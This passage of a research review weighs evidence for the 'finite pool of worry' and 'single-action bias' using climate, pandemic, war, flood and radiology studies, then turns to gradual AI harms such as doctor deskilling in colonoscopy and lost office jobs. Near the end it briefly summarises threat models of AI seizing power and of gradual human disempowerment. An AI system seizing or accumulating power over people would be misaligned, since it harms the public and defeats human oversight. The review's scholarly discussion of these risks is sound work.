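Weber warned that frightening people about one risk could make them worry less about others, because their capacity for worry is limited. Even an accurate simulation that states the odds could have this side effect. If this finite pool of worry exists, campaigners against different hazards are competing for a share of it. People would also worry less about a gradual hazard during a war, a recession or an epidemic, however well they understood the hazard.

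A weaker hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, holds that people who attend more to one threat attend less to others, though they may stay just as worried about them. The two hypotheses are easy to confuse, because someone who stops talking about a risk may seem to have stopped fearing it. Weber's own evidence for a limit on worry came from a very small experiment. The COVID-19 pandemic later allowed much larger tests, most of which found a limit on attention but little sign of a limit on worry.

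### Spacing out bad news

Weber traces the idea to Linville and Fischer's *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events* (1991), which found that people generally preferred to spread emotional events out over time. Someone who expects a large repair bill and a poor exam result, for instance, would rather learn of them on different days. Linville and Fischer proposed that people cope with such events by drawing on limited emotional resources, which take time to renew.

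This is indirect support at best, because the participants chose when events should happen, and nobody measured whether worry about one threat reduced worry about another. The explanation could even contradict the finite pool of worry, which predicts that a second threat would bother people less. A person worn out by one loss has less strength to cope with the next, so a second threat might well seem worse.

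### Fourteen farmers and a dry forecast

Weber's main evidence comes from an experiment that Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) describe in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. In September 2002, 14 farmers from the Pampas, a grain-growing region of Argentina, planned a season on an imaginary farm. They knew what had grown on each of its 12 plots and what prices to expect, and they decided what to plant. They then received a forecast of a very dry spring, typical of a La Niña year, when the tropical Pacific is unusually cool, and went through the same decisions again. In each round they rated four worries from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried"). The averages were:

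| Source of worry | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

The political situation was the same in both rounds, so Hansen and colleagues took the fall in political worry as a sign that worry about the climate had displaced it. But the total of the four worries rose by 2.4 points, when it should have stayed the same if they all drew on a fixed pool. Worry about input prices rose twice as much as worry about the climate. Weber mentions neither this increase nor the number of farmers in her 2006 article.

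The fall in political worry may also have been chance, since it was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Even if it was real, the forecast may not have caused it. Every farmer did the exercise in the same order, and no comparison group repeated it without a forecast. The farmers may have given lower ratings because they were answering the question a second time. Or they may have been as worried about politics as before, but rated it lower because they were comparing it with the drought they had just read about.

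Hansen and colleagues also found that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate. The correlation was −0.50 without the forecast and −0.47 with it. With only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to +0.04, so the true correlation could be zero. The −0.47 adds little evidence because it comes from the same people. Hansen and colleagues also report the correlation for only one of the six pairs that four worries make.

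A fixed pool of worry predicts negative correlations if everyone's four worries add up to the same total and each worry varies equally from person to person. Anyone above average on one worry must then be below average on the others combined, and the average correlation between pairs is −1/(4 − 1), or about −0.33. But people's totals probably differ. An anxious farmer might rate everything at 9 and a calm one everything at 4. Differences like this would produce a positive correlation even if neither farmer could worry more about one thing without worrying less about another.

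Comparisons of different people at a single moment are therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. A better test would follow the same people as a new threat arrives and include a comparison group that doesn't face it. The farmer experiment followed the same people but had no such comparison group. It was part of a pilot project, and its results justified a larger study but could not establish a general limit on human worry.

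### Terrorism and recession

Weber also pointed to the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when growing concern about terrorism seemed to reduce concern about the environment and civil liberties. Other researchers looked at the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review earlier tests in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* and count British and American studies of economic crisis as partial support for the hypothesis, because concern about climate change seemed to fall as the economy shrank.

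These episodes involved millions of people but again had no control group. In the two years after the crash, hackers released emails stolen from climate scientists, and American politicians fought over a bill to limit emissions. Some people may have taken their views from politicians they trusted, and others may have seen less about the climate in the news. Researchers can't easily use national polls to separate these causes from the recession because they all acted at about the same time.

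It is also doubtful that people ran short of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) note in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* that the earlier loss of concern consisted of doubt that climate change was real or serious. People who have merely used up their worry should still believe in the danger. But those who fear losing their jobs have a motive to doubt a problem whose solution might raise their energy bills. A recession could therefore lower concern even if people had no limit on worry.

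### The pandemic as a larger test

COVID-19 gave people a sudden new fear, and researchers who had recently surveyed people about climate change could survey the same people again. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not change detectably on three of four questions about how serious climate change is, and on the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans are causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK alone, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose COVID-19.

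Other events in those 14 months included school strikes over the climate, large protests, wildfires in Australia and a British law to cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2050. These might have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard of six such events and developments, and found that none of the answers was significantly related to changes in how serious they thought climate change was. This makes it less likely that the effects cancelled out, but does not rule it out. A bigger weakness is that the questions were about seriousness, which a person can acknowledge without feeling worried.

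Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) did ask about worry, in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?* They used a panel of 7,998 Norwegians who rated their worry about climate change in January 2020, before Norway detected its first COVID-19 case, and again a year later. Worry fell slightly. The average for all respondents in each year, including those who took part only once, went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. This drop is close to the only decline in the British survey, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

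In a subsample of 2,065 Norwegians, worry about catching the virus did not predict the change in climate worry, and neither did worry about a family member catching it. For one of these measures, the correlation was only 0.03. If the virus had crowded out worry about the climate, climate worry should have fallen most among those who feared the virus most. Climate worry fell significantly only among people born before 1980, yet younger people were about as worried about infection as most older groups. Something other than fear of infection probably lowered climate worry in Norway that year.

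The Norwegian survey was still a weak test, because few people in Norway had died of COVID-19 and most people were not very worried about catching it. The survey measured fear of infection only once, ten months into the pandemic, when people may have got used to the danger. It also didn't cover fears about jobs or loneliness, which could have displaced worry about the climate just as well.

Elsewhere in Europe, climate worry seems to have gone up. In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) used national surveys from 28 countries and found that concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021. People who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more worried about climate change. The researchers concluded that one fear had reinforced the other, but the same correlation would appear if anxious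 people worried more about everything. Overall worry did not fall in 2021, which is better evidence against a fixed pool of worry.

### Less thought, similar worry

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tested both hypotheses in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). They used surveys, social media and news from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not.

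*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early account of the project, draws on about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 took up more of the news, climate change and terrorism took up less. The economy and unemployment took up more, as would be expected when the pandemic was putting people out of work.

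The effects in the survey answers were very small. The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* compares each response with the number of COVID-19 cases that day, controlling for the person's city, age, income and politics. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a tenfold rise in cases went with an increase of about 0.02 points in worry about the climate and about 0.14 points in worry about the economy. How much people thought about the climate fell by about 0.02 points. Terrorism is a useful comparison because it was unrelated to the virus. As cases rose, people thought about terrorism slightly less, but their worry about it did not change.

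These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a surge in one fear reduces the others, and the American sample adds to the evidence against it. People who scored one point higher on COVID-19 worry scored about half a point higher on climate worry, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. The link was much weaker for worry about the economy (0.17) and immigration (0.07), and practically absent for illegal immigration (0.01). A general tendency to worry, or to give high ratings, should have raised all four. But Americans who took the virus seriously may also have tended to take climate science seriously, in ways that questions about party and ideology don't fully capture.

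Sisco and colleagues also looked at changes within individuals, which avoids some of the problems of comparing anxious people with calm ones. People whose worry about COVID-19 increased during the study tended to report more worry about climate change, and the researchers concluded that "worry begets worry". Perceived similarities between the two threats explained only part of the link.

One crisis might also make another easier to believe in. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* reports a survey in which Chinese chief executives rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5. They agreed fairly strongly that climate change was as serious a global crisis as COVID-19 (averaging 3.97), but less strongly that damage to the natural environment had caused the outbreak (3.24). They seem to have seen the pandemic mainly as an example of how bad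 a global crisis can be.

### What climate posts measure

Smirnov and Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion in a well-known study, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), which analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted less about climate change, and expressed less fear and anger when they did. Smirnov and Hsieh regard this as support for the finite pool of worry. Stony Brook Medicine's announcement went further in its title, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022).

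As with the posts about the weather, a fall in the number of posts is mainly evidence about attention rather than concern. Evensen and colleagues compared tweets and survey answers from Britain. The share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half after the pandemic began, from 0.145% to 0.064%. New tweets about COVID-19 made up only about 1.5% of the total, too few to have caused this drop simply by enlarging the total. Yet survey respondents thought climate change was almost exactly as serious as before.

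Facebook posts about climate change fell even more sharply. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) counted every link that American users shared and found that sharing of climate change material fell by 80% as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. It briefly recovered that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts. Such quick changes are more likely to reflect what people were talking about than how worried they were.

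The drop in fearful language is harder to dismiss, because it reflects worry more directly than the number of posts does. But the average tone of posts can change when different people are writing them. Suppose 60 frightened people post about the climate, along with 40 companies, scientists and others who write calmly. If half of the frightened people switch to posting about the virus, the frightened share of those still posting about the climate falls from 60% to 43% (30 of 70), although nobody has become less afraid of climate change. To show that worry itself fell, researchers would have to follow the same users or ask them directly.

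A later analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), addresses some other objections by accounting for daily news coverage of climate change, disasters such as hurricanes and wildfires, and the 2020 presidential election. More severe COVID-19 was still associated with less worry in posts about the climate, though the link was weaker in 2021 and 2022 than in 2020. But daily totals can't rule out a change in who was posting. The weakening link also fits both hypotheses, since by 2022 a rise in cases probably frightened people less and took up less of their attention.

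### War and rising prices

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was another sudden threat, and it came with steep rises in energy and food prices. Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, compared surveys of the 27 EU countries from January 2022, just before the invasion, and the following autumn. Fear of climate change increased in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fell in none. It increased slightly less in countries near the fighting, which may reflect some crowding out. Europe also had a very hot, dry summer between the surveys, so climate fear might have increased more without the war. But if people's capacity for worry were severely limited, climate fear should have fallen in at least one country.

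In autumn 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians living through the war. They asked by telephone how much the war had changed respondents' lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Among those who answered 10, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the first group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry.

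This shows that people can be badly affected by a war and still worry about the climate, but it doesn't show that the war made them worry more, because nobody had asked them the same questions before the invasion. Also, over half of the sample gave the highest answer about the war, and some people choose extreme answers to most survey questions. Those who answered between 6 and 9 were no more worried about the weather than the least affected group, as one might expect if extreme answering explains part of the result. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest instead that only the most severe experiences make people more alert to other dangers.

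Some recent evidence, though, fits the hypothesis. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflict. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large European experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which people supported climate policies less after reading a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after reading one that focused on the climate. An American experiment during the pandemic, Bostrom and colleagues' *Credible Threat* (2020), found that people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were thinking about. Both experiments changed what people were thinking about and measured their support for policies, so limited attention could explain the results even if worry did not fall.

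Rankings of problems are weaker evidence for a finite pool of worry than they may seem. *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* (Collins, 2025) reports a survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52% named war among their top three concerns and 31% named climate change. In the countries that also took part in 2022, when economic hardship came first, the gap between the top concern and climate change had widened from 12 to 16 percentage points. But when people can name only three concerns and more of them choose war, other concerns must be chosen less often, even if everyone is as worried about everything as before. Such surveys show that war and high prices can lower the priority people give to the climate, but not that people have become less worried about it.

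### Why attention might run out when worry does not

Attention is limited, since a person can think about only a few things at once and a front page has room for only a few stories. Worry has no such limit if it means the unease people feel when a threat comes to mind. A woman may be uneasy about the climate, her mother's health and her rent, each when it comes to mind, because she rarely thinks of all three together. This fits the evidence that new threats reliably reduced how much people posted and read about climate change but had little effect on how worried they said they were.

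A survey question also reminds people of the risk before they rate it. Someone who thought about climate change every day in 2019 but once a fortnight in 2020 could truthfully give the same answer both times, despite spending far less time worrying. The surveys are therefore evidence against a limit on how worried people can be when reminded of a threat, but much weaker evidence against a limit on the total time they spend worrying. Researchers could test for a limit on time by contacting people at random moments and asking what, if anything, is worrying them.

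This possibility matters for gradual hazards because felt urgency probably depends on how often people think about a risk. A crisis may push climate change out of conversation, news and politics for months, even if people say they are as concerned about it as before. Campaigners have less reason to fear that alarming people about one hazard will make them calmer about others. But nearly all of these tests were about climate change, which most people had already known about for years. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, in which case a less familiar hazard might be easier to displace. Researchers have also tested directly whether warnings of human extinction from AI reduce concern about its present harms.

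## Stopping after one protective step: farmers, radiologists and later tests

Weber expected people who are alarmed about a hazard to take one step against it and then stop, although further steps would make them safer. She called this the single-action bias. The step need not be the most effective one, and different people may choose different steps. If she is right, frightening the public about a gradual hazard would achieve less than the rest of her account suggests, because such hazards often call for several measures.

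Weber's evidence came from radiologists and from farmers in Illinois and Argentina, and all of it is weaker than her summary implies. Later surveys found that people who have taken one protective step often plan to take others. The core of her explanation is that the first step relieves people's worry, but hardly any research has measured whether it does.

### How one step could end the worry

The explanation builds on the claim that affect drives protective action. Weber describes fear as raising a flag that warns of danger. Once the person takes a protective step, they feel better and the flag comes down. Nothing then prompts a second step, even if most of the danger remains. Weber suggests that stopping after one step served people well in the distant past, when a single action was generally enough.

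Suppose a family rates its worry about flooding at 8 out of 10 and acts only when worry is above 5. It buys a pump that prevents a fifth of the expected damage. If worry fell in proportion to the expected damage, it would drop to 6.4 and the family would take another precaution. But if buying the pump lowers worry to 4, the family will stop there, even though four-fifths of the expected damage remains.

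People can also stop for good reasons. Suppose floods cost a household an average of $1,000 a year, and it can buy two measures, each of which prevents 60% of the damage that would otherwise occur. The first saves $600 a year, and the second saves 60% of the remaining $400, or $240. The household should buy only one if each measure costs $300 a year, but both if each costs $200. Researchers who only count protective steps can't tell whether a household that stopped after one made a mistake.

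### What the farmers did

The idea grew out of surveys of Illinois farmers, the subject of Weber's *Perception and expectation of climate change* (1998). Weber later reported that farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change their production (by irrigating, for example), change their pricing (by securing a crop price on the futures market) or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these.

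Only 48 farmers took part, and about half of them did not believe in global warming, so the pattern probably comes from two dozen people at most. It is also unclear how much the farmers had done, because Financial Advisor's *Climate Change Measures Are a Lot More Popular Than Americans Think* describes them as saying what they would do, or what they wanted the government to do. A farmer who names a favourite remedy has not necessarily ruled out the others. The same article reports that finding a technique they liked seemed to make farmers less aware of other options, but a farmer could overlook those options while remaining just as worried.

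Hansen and colleagues looked for the bias in the experiment where 14 Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after a forecast of a dry spring. The farmers also rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision: what to plant where, the details of growing maize, how to price their crops, and everything else. If people settle on one response, farmers who planned to give more attention to one kind of decision should have planned to give less to others. The researchers found no such pattern. After the forecast, attention to pricing rose from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10 and the other ratings hardly changed.

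Hansen and colleagues had expected to find the bias. They suggest that the exercise could not produce it because the farmers rated imaginary actions all at once, and only a step actually taken would bring relief. This defence is reasonable, but it also means the experiment could not have supported the idea. Weber's 2006 article omits this result and mentions only the supporting evidence, which came from questionnaires about the farmers' real practices. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have crop insurance (−0.47).

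Between 15 and 27 people answered the questionnaires, and only 8% of the farmers, or about two, irrigated. If neither could store grain, the correlation between storage and irrigation would be about −0.50, very close to the reported figure. If one could, it would be only about −0.16, so a single irrigating farmer with a grain store could have removed most of the correlation.

The insurance figures are harder to understand. Hansen and colleagues report that 74% of the farmers had storage and 83% used crop insurance. If these percentages describe the same people, at least 57% must have had both. With yes-or-no answers, the correlation between the two could then be no lower than about −0.27. The reported −0.47 must come from a different question about insurance or a different set of farmers, unless it is a mistake. All the farmers had also used futures contracts to price their crops that season,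 which Weber had counted as a response to global warming in Illinois. Most of them seem to have combined at least three kinds of protection.

Even a reliable negative correlation would have ordinary explanations. A farmer with stored grain has something to sell after a bad harvest and so needs an insurance payment less. Income also matters, because farmers who earned more were more likely to buy insurance. Only 36% of respondents said climate change had affected how they managed their farms, so many may have built their grain stores for other reasons, such as waiting for a better price. The questionnaires didn't show which step came first or whether taking it made anyone less worried.

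### What the radiologists did

Weber's third example is that radiologists often stop searching an X-ray after they find one lesion (an area of damaged or abnormal tissue) and so miss others. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". She cites Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), whose *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* tested ten observers on chest X-rays, some with an artificial nodule added. The observers were less accurate at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule was present. But they spent the same total time on images with no lesions, one lesion or two. In a typical 46-second inspection, they found the nodule after 18 seconds, so they usually kept looking for almost half a minute afterwards.

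Researchers have proposed several other reasons for missing the second lesion, including two that don't depend on feeling satisfied or stopping early. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that people who find one target start looking for others like it and overlook anything different. The first target also takes up attention and memory. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen once they found it.

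There is newer evidence that some people do stop early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people without medical training to look for faint "ghost" faces hidden in pictures of forests. People found a hard-to-see face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when the same picture also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one and 16.5 seconds if there was none. Those who gave up sooner after finding an easy face tended to show a larger drop in performance. Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version found 69% of the hard faces when there was no easy one and 50% when there was.

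Some of this early stopping may have been sensible. Each untrained participant saw 60 pictures. Of the 36 with an easy face, 12 also had a hard one, so someone who had just found an easy face had a one-in-three chance that the picture contained another. Of the 24 without an easy face, 12 had a hard one, a chance of one in two. The participants were not told these odds, but anyone who sensed them would have had good reason to move on sooner after an easy find, especially since the whole task had a time limit.

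The effect in real X-rays may also be changing. Berbaum and Krupinski repeated the test in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Adding nodules did not change how accurately readers detected other abnormalities or how long they looked, but it made them more reluctant to report what they saw.

None of these experiments measured worry, and the people searching were not in danger. If people stop early when looking for ghosts in a forest, they can evidently do so without any fear to relieve. The radiology results therefore do little to support Weber's explanation. They suggest that some people stop simply because a task seems finished, which may also be true of some farmers.

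### Relief or a clear conscience?

Moral licensing can also lead people to stop after one step. Someone who has done a good deed may feel entitled to skip the next one, or even do something less admirable. A man who has given up beef might feel he has earned a flight to Spain. He feels entitled because he thinks well of himself, whereas people showing the single-action bias stop because they are no longer worried.

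Relief and moral licensing predict different things. Buying crop insurance could easily bring a farmer relief, but it is hardly a good deed, so it should not give much moral licence. A gift to a cancer charity might license someone to skip recycling, but it should not calm a fear of floods. The difference also affects what campaigners should do. Financial Advisor's article on Weber's work suggests that appeals to pride may lead to more lasting change than fear does. That is good advice if people stop because they feel relieved, but if they stop because of moral licensing, pride in the first step could be part of the problem.

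Researchers call any effect of one action on the next *spillover*, whether the first action encourages or discourages the second. A 2019 meta-analysis of environmental spillover by Alexander Maki and colleagues found that encouraging one green action slightly raised people's intentions to take another but made almost no difference to what they did. This counts against a strong general tendency to stop after one good deed. It is weaker evidence about the single-action bias, because people often save energy or recycle without being afraid of anything.

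### Households that plan more than one flood measure

Flood protection is a closer test, because the danger is personal and a house may need several changes. In *One and done?*, Noll, Filatova and Need (2022) used a survey of 4,688 households in flood-prone coastal areas of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands. Respondents said whether they had made or intended to make each of eight structural changes, such as strengthening the foundations, raising the electricity meter or fitting valves that stop water from flowing back up the pipes.

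Households that had already made some changes were more likely to plan another. Each change a household had already made multiplied its odds of planning a particular new one by 1.3 to 2.0, depending on the measure. Each other change it was planning multiplied those odds by 1.8 to 2.8. These figures are adjusted for worry, expected cost, confidence in the measure, country and several other differences between households. Noll and colleagues suggest that people may plan structural changes together because the measures work well in combination and doing them together can save money.

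These results make it unlikely that most people lose interest in protection after one step, but they barely test Weber's explanation. The researchers compared households with the same level of worry, which would hide the effect if a first step discourages a second by lowering worry.

Without these adjustments, households that had made more changes planned slightly fewer new ones (a correlation of −0.12). This may not reflect the bias, because a household that has made three of the eight changes has only five left to plan. When the researchers kept worry in the analysis but left out other planned changes, past changes made little difference to new plans. Households in more dangerous places may also take more steps of every kind, which would hide any tendency to stop. The survey recorded only what people intended to do next.

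### Does adapting make farmers less willing to cut emissions?

The single-action bias could have a larger consequence for climate policy. People who adapt to climate change, for instance by draining their fields better, might feel safe enough to lose interest in mitigation (cutting the emissions that cause it). This would be a form of risk compensation, in which partial protection makes people less careful.

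In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) tested part of this idea on 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a short animated video presenting cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, as a way to adapt to climate change. Others watched a version presenting the same crops as a way to reduce climate change, and a control group saw no video. The farmers then said how strongly they supported a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions, though only 369 answered every question needed for this comparison.

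Farmers who watched the adaptation video supported the agreement more than the control group did. The mitigation video had no significant effect on support. Neither video affected whether farmers later applied for a government subsidy for planting cover crops. Hearing about adaptation therefore seems to have increased farmers' support for mitigation policy without changing what they did in their own fields.

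Byfuglien and colleagues review earlier experiments with similar results. Carrico and colleagues found in 2015 that people who read mock newspaper articles about helping farmers adapt saw climate change as a greater risk and more strongly supported both adaptation and mitigation policies. Urban and colleagues ran five experiments in four countries, and in two of them a focus on adaptation improved attitudes towards mitigation. A likely reason is that talk of preparing for droughts and floods reminds people that the danger is real.

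But hearing about a protective step is different from taking one. A farmer who watches a video about adapting has a new reason to worry and hasn't yet done anything to relieve that worry. On Weber's account, the farmer's interest in mitigation should fall after he or she has planted the crop or paid for the drainage. These experiments show that campaigners can talk about adaptation without weakening support for mitigation, but they don't show whether adapting itself weakens that support.

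### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would measure people's worry before and after a real first step, and offer them a second step that was still clearly worth taking. Surveys of people at a single moment can't do this. *Adoption of Individual Flood Damage Mitigation Measures in New York City* leaves perceived risk out of its analysis because one-off surveys cannot show clearly how it affects the decision to protect a home. If people with flood barriers are calm, the barriers may have calmed them, or they may already have been calm and installed the barriers because they liked improving their homes.

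*Values, Bias, and Stressors Affect Intentions to Adapt to Coastal Flood Risk* (2019), a survey of New York neighbourhoods affected by Hurricane Sandy, treats single-action bias as a trade-off that households make between ways of adapting. Under that definition, a household could show the bias because of cost alone, so a test of Weber's explanation also has to measure worry.

Following the same people over time would help test the single-action bias. In *The intention-behavior gap in climate change adaptation*, Osberghaus, Botzen and Kesternich compared what more than 5,000 German households intended to do about floods and heat with what they later did. Researchers could also use surveys like this to measure worry before and after each protective step. They would still need a comparison group, because worry can fade for other reasons, such as a few dry years. Nobody appears to have tested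 the bias in people's responses to AI.

In a stronger design, researchers would give a free first measure to some worried households, chosen at random. If water can enter cellars through the windows or back up through the drains, for example, they could seal the windows of half the houses and then offer every household a drain valve at the same low price. The valve would be at least as useful in the sealed houses, and perhaps more so, because it does little good in a cellar that will flood through the windows anyway. If the single-action bias is real, households with sealed windows should still become less worried and buy fewer valves than the others.

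Researchers could then remind some of the households with sealed windows that their drains were still open. If they had stopped because they felt relieved, the reminder should revive their worry and lead more of them to buy the valve, but it should make little difference if they were short of money.

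## Two slow AI harms that show up mainly in statistics: doctors' skills and missing jobs

Most of the evidence on gradual hazards comes from climate change, but some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm just as slowly. Discussions of AI catastrophe are usually about sudden events, such as an attack with an engineered disease or a seizure of power by AI systems. Two arguments from 2025 instead concern a gradual decline, and Weber's account implies that people would be too calm about it.

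Nobody can yet observe how people react to a slow catastrophe of this kind, but researchers have measured two smaller changes that may be slow harms from AI. After AI came into routine use, doctors in Poland found growths in the bowel less often when working without it than they had before. The United States also has fewer office jobs than it would if earlier trends had continued. People could hardly have detected either change from their own experience, yet American workers have become more afraid that technology will make their jobs obsolete.

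### Catastrophe in small steps

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk hypothesis (2025), many comparatively mild harms from AI could together cause a catastrophe. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, these harms would gradually weaken economic and political systems until society became likely to collapse. They include manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. Kasirzadeh compares the process to boiling a frog, the same metaphor Moore and colleagues used for people who stop noticing warmer weather.

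Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on human work. Someone can buy coffee, for example, because somebody needed her labour and paid her for it.

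If AI can do most work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose business to firms that don't. Workers will then have less to spend, and strikes will do less damage. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care what its citizens want. Firms can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to influence what happens to them or even get what they need to survive.

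People might not notice this. In one version of the argument, they remain well off in a growing economy while their share of economic power shrinks. Societies have also always needed human labour, so nobody has experienced what happens when they stop needing it. Even people who did notice might struggle to respond, because resisting would put them at a disadvantage against competitors who used AI.

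Jedlička objects that both arguments leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to new technology. Both include feedback that makes the harm worse, but not feedback that slows it, such as strikes, protests, new laws or open conflict. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without reflecting on what was happening. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology does.

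This is a good objection to treating a smooth decline as the most likely future, but a weaker one to the claim that such a decline is possible. Kulveit and colleagues do at least ask whether people would notice the decline and coordinate to stop it. People must also realise that a harm is happening before protest can slow it.

### Fewer adenomas without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Some of these growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now examine the video during the procedure and draw a box around anything suspicious.

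Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had begun using AI performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study used the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The review reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

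The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69). But nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so the patients may have changed in ways the records didn't capture, and detection may vary with the season or have been falling already. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors' performance declines in this way.

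A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across, which they could record without waiting for laboratory results:

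| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, who are most like those in Poland, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish estimate of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) lies outside that range, but the two intervals overlap, so a modest decline would be compatible with both studies.

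The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it for some patients and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. They point to evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use AI. A doctor who has come to rely on AI might search less carefully when working without it, then return to old habits once it is removed altogether. This would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, but it could still harm patients whose doctors sometimes work without AI.

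Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after its introduction. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a harmful effect of AI.

### What one doctor could notice

Suppose the Polish fall was real and each doctor's rate dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. Statisticians can calculate how many procedures it would take to detect this reliably. By convention, they often ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number needed in each period is approximately:

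n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 procedures before the change and 820 after it. The Polish researchers had slightly fewer, even after combining 19 doctors' records.

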